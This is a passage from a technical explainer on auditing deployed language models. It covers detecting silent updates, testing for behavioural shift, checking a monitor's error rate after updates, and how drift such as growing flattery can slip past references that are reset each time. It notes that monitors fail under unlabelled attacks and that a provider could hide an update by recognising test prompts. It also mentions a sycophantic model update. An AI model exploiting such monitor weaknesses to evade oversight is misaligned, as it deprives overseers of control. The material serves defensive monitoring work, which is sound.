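ratio = (loss under new version + c) / (loss under old version + c)

The small constant c prevents division by numbers close to zero. A strongly negative difference or a low ratio suggests that the case was in the update. Which measure works better depends on how training changes the loss. If the loss is a squared distance, one training step of size η on a single case multiplies its loss by (1 − 2η)², or 0.64 for η = 0.1, so the ratio identifies the case exactly. If the loss is a plain distance, the step subtracts η from it, so the difference identifies the case exactly. The auditor needs the actual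 scores from both versions. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, if the auditor knows only whether each version classifies a case correctly, the old version's result adds nothing to the new version's.

They tested classifiers rather than models that write text. The table gives the membership test's accuracy for small updates, using the better of two simple scores in each case. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

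| Data | New data only: new version | New data only: both versions | Old and new data: new version | Old and new data: both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 53% | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Photographs | 53% | 65% | 59% | 61% |
| Purchase histories | 51% | 57% | 51% | 55% |
| Film reviews | 50% | 63% | 50% | 58% |

The old version helps in every case, and more so when the owner trains only on the new data. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because choosing the threshold requires knowing that half the cases are members.

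An auditor who has a snapshot from before each update can also estimate when a case entered the training data. For the photographs, comparing neighbouring versions gave the right answer, including the right update, 50.8% of the time after two updates and 38.1% after eight. Guessing would give 25% and 6.25%. An auditor with only the first and last versions can test whether a case entered at some point but cannot tell when.

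The test's accuracy also depends on how different the new data is. When an update moved an image classifier from aeroplanes and cats to cars and birds, which the old version handled badly, accuracy rose from 56% to 69% as the change grew larger. With an easier change, from cars and cats to trucks and dogs, accuracy fell from 69% to 56%. Updating a language model on an unfamiliar domain may expose its new training texts more than a routine update does, although nobody tested this on language models in these experiments.

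### Evidence about earlier data

In the first section's example, a bank fine-tunes a model on customer letters in January and on program code in June. If an auditor tests a January letter by comparing the July model with the original, the June training makes the result less clear and may also have made the model forget the letter.

The following calculation uses the gap and spread from the Pythia experiment. It assumes that the June training adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.10 nats.

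| Models compared | Gap between members and non-members | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| February model and original | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.69 |
| July model and original, nothing forgotten | 0.062 | 0.133 | 0.63 |
| July model and original, half forgotten | 0.031 | 0.133 | 0.57 |

Evidence can therefore weaken even if the model forgets nothing. Comparing the February model with the original remains as informative as it was in February, if the bank kept both.

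How much a real model forgets probably depends on the kind of update. In the contamination experiments, further SFT on clean data left the traces detectable, while GRPO weakened them. Including the January letters in the June training data would renew their trace. The amount of other data also seems to matter. When Ilić and colleagues enlarged a fine-tuning set from 10,000 to 250,000 texts, EZ-MIA's AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.724, but their model trained on all the texts together rather than one group after another.

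A newer reference can be worse. The May snapshot is the right reference for auditing the June code but the wrong one for the January letters, because it was already trained on them. If the June training makes the model forget those letters, its loss may rise more on them than on comparable letters it was never trained on. The test would then score members lower than non-members, the reverse of what it should do. For each batch of data, the bank therefore needs the model versions from just before and just after training on it.

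The February model and the original can show whether the bank used a letter, but only the July model can show whether customers' data is still exposed in the system now in use. A low score from the July model may mean that the letter was never in the training data, that the model has forgotten it, or that noise from later training hides the signal.

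## How can one tell that the deployed model has changed?

If a service returns log-probabilities, a customer can detect very small changes to the model for less than a dollar a year. This shows only that something changed. The customer needs a second test to find out whether the model now behaves differently, and a third to find out whether a particular monitor now makes more mistakes.

### What the provider discloses

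A company that hosts its own model can compare a hash of the weight files (a short code computed from their contents) with an earlier hash. A customer of someone else's service often knows only the model's name. In April 2025, OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o for an update that made the model unusually agreeable, and withdrew the update within four days.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, cite this case and examine system_fingerprint, a field OpenAI's API returns to identify the configuration that served a request. Over two months, they sent identical requests to six model names and collected 69,600 values. Even the four dated versions, which are supposed to stay fixed, returned between 37 and 163 different values each, and the most common value never accounted for more than 18.8% of responses. A new value can reflect different hardware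 or software as well as new weights, so it is a poor signal of an update. OpenAI has also deprecated the field.

### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Logprob tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues introduced in the first section, compares the log-probabilities of a reply's first token at two times. In this invented example, the API returns three tokens, and the customer made four recordings before a suspected update and four after it.

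| Token | Average log-probability before | Average after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| I | −1.60 | −1.51 | 0.09 |
| X | −2.30 | −2.26 | 0.04 |

The test statistic is the average of the last column, 0.06 nats. There are 70 ways to split eight recordings into two groups of four. If nothing has changed, the split into "before" and "after" should look like any other. If only that split and its mirror image give a difference of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, which is the lowest possible with four recordings per group. Ten per group allow 184,756 splits, so the p-value can fall to about 0.001%.

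The recordings vary because computers round intermediate results. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. Differences in chips, software and batching change the order of additions. In mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their sub-networks, other customers' requests can also affect which ones a token passes through. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model always chose the most probable token, yet produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

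The permutation test assumes that this noise is similar in both sets of recordings. If a customer compares recordings from a busy afternoon with recordings from a quiet night, a difference in server load could look like an update.

### How small a change can the test detect?

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, with 58 slightly altered variants of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were trained for 1 to 512 steps, using either full fine-tuning or low-rank adapters (LoRA), with one conversation per step. Others had some of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. Each test compared ten samples per prompt from the original model with ten from a variant.

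One study compared logprob tracking with model equality testing, which compares whole answers, and with tracking accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU.

| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small MMLU test | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so logprob tracking's main advantage over the MMLU test is its lower cost. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt per hour, so collecting ten recordings takes ten hours.

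The methods differed widely in their sensitivity to some kinds of change. Logprob tracking still had an AUROC of at least 0.9 when only about one weight in a thousand had been removed. The MMLU test reached that level only when one weight in 16 had been removed, and model equality testing only when half had been.

All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's restricted form, which can reproduce only part of a full update. They also used the same very low learning rate for both. Owners usually train adapters at a much higher rate, so real adapter updates may be easier to detect than the benchmark suggests.

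### Changes in live services

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 recordings with the next 24. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference exceeded 1 nat and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the published weights to stay in use. No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same, so the provider had probably changed the tokenizer rather than the model.

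Because the rule is strict, ordinary noise is unlikely to have caused many of these alarms. But a threshold of 1 nat would probably miss a single fine-tuning step, so the count does not measure how often providers make small updates.

Many services cannot be tracked this way because they do not return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider that wanted to hide an update could also recognise the test prompt and keep answering it with the old model.

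### Services that return only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts for which the two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most probable token, but when two are nearly tied, rounding noise decides between them. An unchanged model therefore keeps returning both tokens over repeated queries. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

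The method sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five prompts. Each later test needs only three new answers per prompt. The score is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's old and new shares. If the reference answers are half "A" and half "B", new answers of A, A and B give a distance of 0.17, and three As give 0.5.

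The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever one of the tied answers is missing, would fail with so few new answers. If the tie is exact and the answers are independent, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to a prompt 25% of the time, so 76% of tests would produce a false alarm on at least one of the five prompts. Ten new answers per prompt would reduce that share to 1%. In their experiments, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead averaged the distances over the prompts.

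On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost. The $2.20 covers a complete test of 15 requests every hour, so it is not directly comparable with the $0.14 for logprob tracking.

Near ties are common. A search of 131 live endpoints found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of them. In a separate trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One of these matches a public changelog, which shows that the provider Together AI had begun redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice its size. After any change, the customer has to search for new prompts, because a tie in one model rarely carries over to another.

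Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced, compares longer answers position by position. Suppose two answers to the same prompt from the old model have the same token at 20 of 50 positions on average, two from the new model match at 22, and an old and a new answer match at 15. The score is

20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12

For an unchanged model, all three averages would be about equal and the score would be close to zero. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized or watermarked versions of a model. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 texts more than half the time after one epoch, even when those texts were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. These changes are larger than most of those in TinyChange, which may explain the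 lower score there.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. To detect changes over time, a customer would use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference.

A provider may also send only some requests to a new model, for example during a gradual rollout. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested how well customers can detect this when honest providers also differ in temperature, repetition penalties and system prompts. It adapted model equality testing and the rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which checks a service's answers against a locally run copy of the model. With thresholds loose enough to allow for those differences, neither test ever detected that another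 model was answering 10% of 200 requests.

*API-TAIL* proposes scoring each answer with a local copy of the expected model. The method adjusts the temperature to remove any shift common to all the answers, then counts the answers that are still highly improbable. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and flagged no honest endpoint more than 6.9% of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing. Customers cannot use the method for closed models because it needs the expected model's weights.

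### Has the model's behaviour changed?

A model can change detectably without getting better or worse at its job. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for a change in one chosen behaviour. An automatic scorer rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The old and new models answer the same prompts, and the test treats their scores as a series of bets that the two models differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt

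new wealth = old wealth × [1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)] / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to make wealth grow, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. If the models differ by no more than ε, wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks the result.

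Suppose φ is 0.05 higher for the old model than for the new one on every prompt. With ε = 0, wealth grows by 5% per prompt and passes 20 after 62 prompts. With ε = 0.03, wealth takes 160 prompts to pass 20, and with ε = 0.05 it shrinks and the alarm never sounds. Real scores vary from prompt to prompt, so wealth rises and falls along the way.

The 5% limit assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the same source and that φ stays within fixed bounds. The test is certain to detect any larger change eventually, but only if training makes φ's bets good enough.

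Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three models and tested for a rise in toxicity. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. The test needed only about 100 prompts to detect a large difference in translation quality between two models. The auditor needs responses from both versions, so someone has to keep the old model or store enough of its responses in advance.

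The test can miss behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, and it covers only what the scorer measures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that a single overall score would have missed a change concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. It also found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer hid most of the change. An audit should therefore use the same reasoning settings as the deployed system.

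Ordinary tests lose their error guarantee when an operator repeats them. An hourly test with a false positive rate of 1% gives about 88 false alarms a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common practice of comparing recent scores with a baseline after every new observation, each time with a test at the 5% significance level. This produced false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Continuous logprob tracking therefore needs either a much stricter threshold, as in the live trial of Chauvin and colleagues, or a sequential test like that of Richter and colleagues.

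### Has this monitor's error rate changed?

A change detector is more sensitive than a monitor because it compares a shift with the noise between identical requests. A monitor's errors depend on the shift's size relative to the differences between texts, which are much larger than that noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats and an update shifts log-probabilities by 0.02 nats. With ten recordings before the update and ten after, the shift is 4.5 standard errors, which is easy to detect. In a monitor whose harmless texts have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the same shift raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Detecting a single fine-tuning step is therefore no evidence that the monitor's threshold has to move.

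Changes in traffic can also affect the error rate, so the operator has to measure it directly on labelled cases from both groups. How the operator uses those cases depends on what the monitor scores.

| What the monitor scores | Check after an update |
|---|---|
| Prompts or documents, using the deployed model's probabilities | Rescore the stored texts with the new model |
| Prompts, using only an outside model | Score recent prompts and attacks designed for the new model, since the stored texts' scores cannot change |
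| The deployed model's output | Have the new model answer the stored prompts, then label and score its answers |

In this invented example, a self-scoring prompt filter checks the same stored prompts before and after an update. The operator should leave the threshold and all other settings unchanged.

| Cases | Number | Flagged before | Flagged after | Newly flagged | No longer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
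| Harmless | 2,000 | 20 (1.0%) | 46 (2.3%) | 31 | 5 |
| Attacks | 300 | 240 (80%) | 234 (78%) | 6 | 12 |

After the update, the filter newly flagged 31 harmless prompts and stopped flagging 5. If the update had not affected the false positive rate, these two numbers would be about equal, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 77,000 tests, so the rate has clearly risen. The new rate is probably between 1.7% and 3.1% (95% interval).

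The result for attacks is less clear, because a split as uneven as 12 to 6 occurs by chance about 24% of the time. But the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 1 percentage point to a loss of about 5, so the filter may have become noticeably worse at catching attacks. A larger set of attacks would narrow this range.

Small sets of harmless prompts can be misleading too. If the false positive rate tripled from 1% to 3%, a set of 100 harmless prompts would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. For the same reason, the operator needs enough prompts of each main kind, such as code or medical questions.

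*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends tracking the share of stored cases whose outcome differs between versions. In the example, this is 1.8% of harmless prompts and 6% of attacks. Somebody should inspect the cases that changed, but their share is not an error rate, since some decisions change for the better. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh cases alongside the permanent set.

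An operator can run this check whenever a change detector raises an alarm. The operator should also run it on a regular schedule to catch changes in traffic and updates that are too small or too well hidden for the alarm system to detect.

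## How can a monitor be made reliable again after an update?

Resetting the threshold is enough if an update has shifted all of a monitor's scores by about the same amount. If the scores of harmless and harmful cases have moved closer together, the operator needs a different reference model or a correction to the old one. Such repairs have worked well in some tests of machine-text detectors. But if the operator keeps matching the reference to the deployed model, comparing the two no longer shows how far the deployed model has moved over many updates.

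| Repair | What the operator needs | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Recent harmless cases | The false positive rate |
| Replace the reference | A newer model or a stored snapshot | Sensitivity to later changes, or the right baseline for a membership test |
| Retrain the reference | A few thousand outputs of the updated model | Separation between human and machine text |
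| Correct the reference by retrieval | A large store of outputs, searched at every token | Separation between human and machine text |

### Resetting the threshold

An operator who has scored n harmless cases since the update can compute, for each new case,

p-value = (1 + number of harmless cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and flag the case if the p-value is at most 1%. If six of 1,000 harmless prompts score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 7/1,001, or 0.7%, so the monitor flags it. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, explain the guarantee behind this rule. If new harmless cases come from the same source as the stored ones, and all are independent, the monitor flags at most 1% of them on average. The scores can have any distribution, so heavy tails do no damage.

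The average is over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With one particular sample, the true rate can be well off target.

| Harmless cases | Standard error at a 1% rate | Likely range of the true rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 points | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The relative error in the estimated false positive rate depends on how many harmless cases lie above the threshold. With 100 of them, the error is about 10%. Getting 100 takes a sample of 10,000 harmless cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and 100,000 at a rate of 0.1%. An operator who sets separate thresholds for code and for medical questions needs a sample of that size for each.

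Recent traffic also contains attacks that nobody has noticed. These tend to score high, which pushes the threshold up, so the monitor flags fewer harmless prompts than intended but also misses more attacks. Suppose 2% of the sample are attacks, and the scores of attacks and harmless prompts follow normal curves two standard deviations apart. A threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts would flag only 0.46% and catch 27% of attacks instead of 37%.

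Deleting the highest scores from the sample without checking them overcorrects. In the same example, removing the top 2% would raise the false positive rate to about 2.1%, because many of the deleted prompts were harmless. Bashari and colleagues recommend labelling the highest-scoring cases, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only the confirmed attacks. In their experiments on nine datasets, unnoticed outliers reduced the number of detections, and this partial cleaning recovered some of the lost detections without raising the error rate above its target.

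To check whether resetting the threshold was enough, the operator has to score known attacks as well as harmless traffic. The reset returns the false positive rate to 1% even if the monitor's scores no longer separate attacks from harmless traffic.

### Resetting it continuously

Some deployed models change too often for occasional resets. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a rule that adjusts the threshold after every case. They developed it for prediction intervals, but it carries over to a monitor if "error" means a false alarm on a harmless case:

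next α = current α + γ × (target − error)

Here α is the false positive rate the monitor currently uses to set its threshold, and γ is the step size. The error is 1 if the monitor flagged the latest harmless case and 0 if it did not. With a target of 1% and a γ of 0.005, a false alarm lowers α from 1% to 0.505%, so the monitor flags fewer cases. Each harmless case that passes raises α by 0.005 percentage points, so it takes 99 of them to bring α back to 1%.

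Over a long enough period, the share of false alarms approaches the target however the scores change. No assumption about the data is necessary, because α can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it falls below 0 the monitor flags nothing, and α starts to rise again. After T cases, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(larger of starting α and 1 − starting α, plus γ) / (T × γ)

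Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate stayed near the target even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed setting failed.

The guarantee is much weaker for a monitor with a 1% target. With a γ of 0.005, the bound after 10,000 harmless cases is 2 percentage points, so the average false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3%. A γ of 0.05 tightens the bound to 0.2 points, but then a single false alarm pushes α down to −4%, and the monitor flags nothing until about 80 more harmless cases have passed.

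The rule also requires labels showing which cases were harmless. If an operator skips the labelling and counts every alarm as an error, the rule holds constant the share of all traffic that the monitor flags. If attacks then rise from almost none to 5% of traffic, the threshold climbs until only 1% of all cases exceed it. When the mean scores of harmless cases and attacks are two standard deviations apart, this lowers the detection rate from 37% to 17%. It is safer to have people label a random sample of traffic and to update α using only the harmless cases in it.

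### Replacing the reference model

For an alarm based on KL divergence, the natural replacement for the old reference model is a snapshot of the updated model, taken once the operator has accepted it. In the earlier example, subtracting the new average score left an alarm that caught only about 30% of misbehaving responses. If the new reference is an exact copy of the updated model, ordinary responses score zero again and the old alarm level works as before. But everything the update introduced, wanted or not, also scores zero.

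A membership test may need an older reference instead, namely the version from just before the model trained on the texts in question.

For detectors of machine-written text, a newer reference isn't necessarily better. *DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested Fast-DetectGPT with three scoring models on text by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024). The table shows the AUROCs.

| Scoring model | Biomedical answers | News | Stories |
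|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B (2021) | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.945 |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 0.888 | 0.913 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 0.776 | 0.939 | 0.883 |

The oldest and smallest scorer did best on all three kinds of text. On the biomedical answers, moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 would have lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.11. An operator should therefore test a new base model on labelled texts before adopting it, and set a new threshold for any replacement.

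### Retraining the reference on new outputs

DALD, short for Distribution-Aligned LLMs Detection, keeps the old scoring model and trains it to imitate the model whose text the detector should recognise. The method needs only text, so it also works for closed models that reveal no probabilities:

1. Collect prompts and responses from exactly the version in use. Zeng and colleagues took 5,000 pairs each for ChatGPT and GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and selected them by date to match the version. For Claude 3 Opus, they sent WildChat prompts to the model themselves.
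2. Train a low-rank adapter on the scoring model, counting the loss only on the responses. Llama-2-7B with a rank-16 adapter took less than ten minutes on four A6000 graphics processors.
3. Use the adapted model in an existing detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT.

For the test texts, Zeng and colleagues drew 150 human texts from each of three collections: PubMedQA (biomedical research), XSum (news) and WritingPrompts (short stories). They then had the commercial models write counterparts. All the AUROCs below are for Fast-DetectGPT with Llama-2-7B as the scorer, so the training is the only difference.

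| Generating model and text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biomedical | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4, biomedical | 0.800 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4, news | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4, stories | 0.930 | 0.998 |

The training texts were general conversations, so the gain on biomedical text probably does not come from learning about biomedicine. Performance rose quickly with the number of examples, matching the baseline at 500 to 1,000 and levelling off at around 2,000.

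A scorer trained only on GPT-4's outputs also worked on text from other models. It reached 0.983 on ChatGPT's biomedical answers, compared with 0.985 for a scorer trained on ChatGPT's own outputs. On Claude 3 Opus the figures were 0.988 and 0.994. The same GPT-4-trained scorer reached 0.988 on biomedical text from GPT-4o, a later model, but Zeng and colleagues give no result for the unadapted scorer on GPT-4o, so we don't know how much the training helped there.

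With 150 texts per group, the standard error is about 0.03 at an AUROC of 0.80 and 0.01 at 0.98, so the gain on GPT-4's biomedical text is much too large to be due to chance. Results with 300 and 500 texts were nearly the same. But 150 human texts are too few to measure detection at a false positive rate of 1%, because that rate would allow only one or two false alarms.

There are other reasons for caution. The reported AUROC for Claude 3 Opus on biomedical text differs between tables (0.942, 0.963 and 0.994), although the test appears to be the same. The method did less well on the open model Mistral-7B, with an AUROC of only 0.773 on biomedical text and 0.882 on news. The accompanying proof assumes that training brings the scorer close to the target model at almost every position. Whether a few thousand examples are enough to achieve this has to be tested empirically.

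The largest doubt comes from *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reran the published adapted Llama-2-7B on text from eight commercial models. With that scorer, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.893 with its usual scorers. On GPT-4, the adapted scorer reached 0.899 and the usual scorers 0.900, whereas Zeng and colleagues had averaged 0.991 with the adapted scorer on texts from the same three collections. On GPT-4 Turbo, the adapted scorer did worse, at 0.811 against 0.854. Wong and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. An operator should expect the gain to vary from version to version, and should measure it.

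### Correcting a fixed reference by retrieval

The competing method, kNNProxy, leaves the reference model unchanged and corrects its probabilities with examples. To prepare, the operator runs the reference model over a collection of machine-written text. For every position, the program stores the model's internal representation of the preceding words together with the token that came next. When the detector later scores a text, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and notes which tokens followed them. It then mixes the two sources:

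corrected probability = λ × reference model's probability + (1 − λ) × share among the retrieved examples

The closest examples get the most weight. In the invoice sentence from the first section, the general model gave "overdue" a probability of 0.02. Suppose the program retrieves four contexts with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and "overdue" followed the ones weighted 0.4 and 0.2. Its weighted share of the examples is 0.6, and with λ at 0.5 the corrected probability is 0.31. The log-probability rises from −3.91 to −1.17. The full method sets λ separately for each token and relies more on the examples when they are close and plentiful.

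It also replaces any log-probability below a fixed limit with the limit itself, so that a few badly predicted tokens cannot dominate the score.

| Detector and test | Usual reference | With kNNProxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, eight commercial models | 0.893 | 0.954 |
| Binoculars, eight commercial models | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Binoculars, paraphrased and altered texts, by topic | 0.870 | 0.999 |
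| Binoculars, paraphrased and altered texts, by generating model | 0.833 | 0.998 |

The Fast-DetectGPT comparison also changes the scoring models, from GPT-J and GPT-Neo to the two Falcon models. The Binoculars rows use the same pair of models throughout. Part of the gain comes from the limit on low log-probabilities rather than from matching the generating model. In one series of tests, retrieval raised the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.911, and the limit raised it further to 0.943. An operator could apply such a limit to an existing detector without building a retrieval store.

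The near-perfect results on altered texts depend on a store built from the training part of the same benchmark. When the store came from one generating model and the test texts from others, the average F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.737 for plain Binoculars. When the store covered one topic and the test texts covered others, the scores were 0.909 and 0.774. These results are more relevant to an operator whose model has just changed. Sending each text to one of several topic-specific stores added almost nothing, with an F1 of 0.911.

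Wong and colleagues present retrieval as the less resource-intensive method because it involves no training. This is true of setup, but the detector must then search the store for every token. Their largest store has 6 million entries, which take up about 55 GB uncompressed, at Falcon's 4,544 numbers per entry and 16 bits per number. A smaller store of 10,000 entries gave an AUROC of 0.879. Retrieval is most attractive if the deployed model changes often, since adding examples to a store is easier than retraining and revalidating a model.

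### Why GPT-4's outputs help to recognise Claude

Both repairs transfer well between models. In kNNProxy, a store of GPT-4's texts worked better on Claude 3 Opus than a store of a Claude model's texts (0.975 against 0.937), though the two stores may have differed in more than their source. This seems to conflict with the experiments on tweets, where a sister model, fine-tuned from the same original on similar data, was often a worse scorer for Fast-DetectGPT than the original.

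The choice of training text could explain both findings. DALD and kNNProxy adapt the reference to machine-written text, while Dawkins and colleagues trained the sister models on human-written tweets. A detector needs a reference that assigns lower loss to machine text than to human text, and training on either kind lowers the loss on that kind. The losses in the following example are invented.

| Reference | Loss on human tweets | Loss on machine tweets | Gap |
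|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Trained on machine text | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Trained on human tweets | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Commercial assistants share many stylistic habits, so a reference that has learned GPT-4's style will also assign higher likelihood to Claude's text. Zeng and colleagues suggest that current closed models have similar distributions. A sister model has learned the style of human tweets, but real tweets share that style with the fine-tuned generator's imitations. The exact generating model still outperforms both the original model and the sister model because it matches the peculiarities of its own output.

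The effect of training probably also depends on how similar the two models are at the start. Llama-2-7B is unrelated to GPT-4, so training could bring it much closer. The original Llama model was already closely related to its fine-tuned version, so there was less room for improvement.

Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. A direct test would train one copy of the original Llama model on 2,000 human tweets and another on 2,000 posts by the fine-tuned model, then compare them as scorers. If the explanation is right, the second copy should be the better scorer. Until someone runs that test, an operator who retrains a reference model should use the deployed model's own outputs rather than its fine-tuning data.

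Training the reference model on the deployed model's outputs is worthwhile only for detectors of machine-written text. It removes the signal from an alarm based on KL divergence, and it helps a prompt filter little because the filter scores text that users wrote.

### When the reference follows the model

RL developers also replace reference models, but they do it so that the model can keep improving. Many RL methods subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the model in training and a fixed reference, usually the starting model. As training goes on, the penalty can grow until it blocks further improvement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on training a small reasoning model, describes periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot and restarting the optimiser, typically when test scores fell or stopped rising. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*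 (2024) describes the same technique under the name ProRL.

Other work supports resetting the reference during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets did better than keeping the first reference and gradually weakening the penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that resets let a model keep improving without losing the range of good answers it started with.

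None of this is evidence that a monitor should also reset its reference, because developers reset the reference to let the model move further, whereas a monitor has to record how far the model has moved. After each reset, the divergence in the training log starts again from near zero, so an operator who uses that log as a drift alarm sees only the change since the last reset.

Small accepted changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a model opens 10% of its replies with flattery, and each of five updates raises that share by 4 percentage points. An alarm sounds when the KL divergence between versions, calculated only on whether a reply opens with flattery, reaches 0.02 nats.

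| Update | Share of replies with flattery | Divergence from the previous version | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.004 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.004 | 0.154 |

The alarm never sounds if the reference moves after each update, even though the habit has tripled, but it sounds at the second update if the reference is frozen. Adding up the five small divergences does not help much, because they total only 0.028. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so five equal steps in the same direction produce far more than five times the divergence of one.

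Medical regulators call a similar problem bio-creep. A new drug may pass a trial by being only slightly worse than the current one, and after several such trials the approved drug can be much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy ones it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one of these measures and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, the proposed versions slowly got worse. In another, they improved at first, then alternately declined and recovered.

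| Versions a new one had to be acceptable against | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, rise then swings |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Comparing each update only with the last version let sensitivity fall from 0.79 to 0.72, and specificity fell by the same amount. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but in the other simulation the first version was so weak that almost any update passed, including ones that undid earlier improvements. Testing against every approved version avoided both failures, though it was somewhat slower to adopt large improvements.

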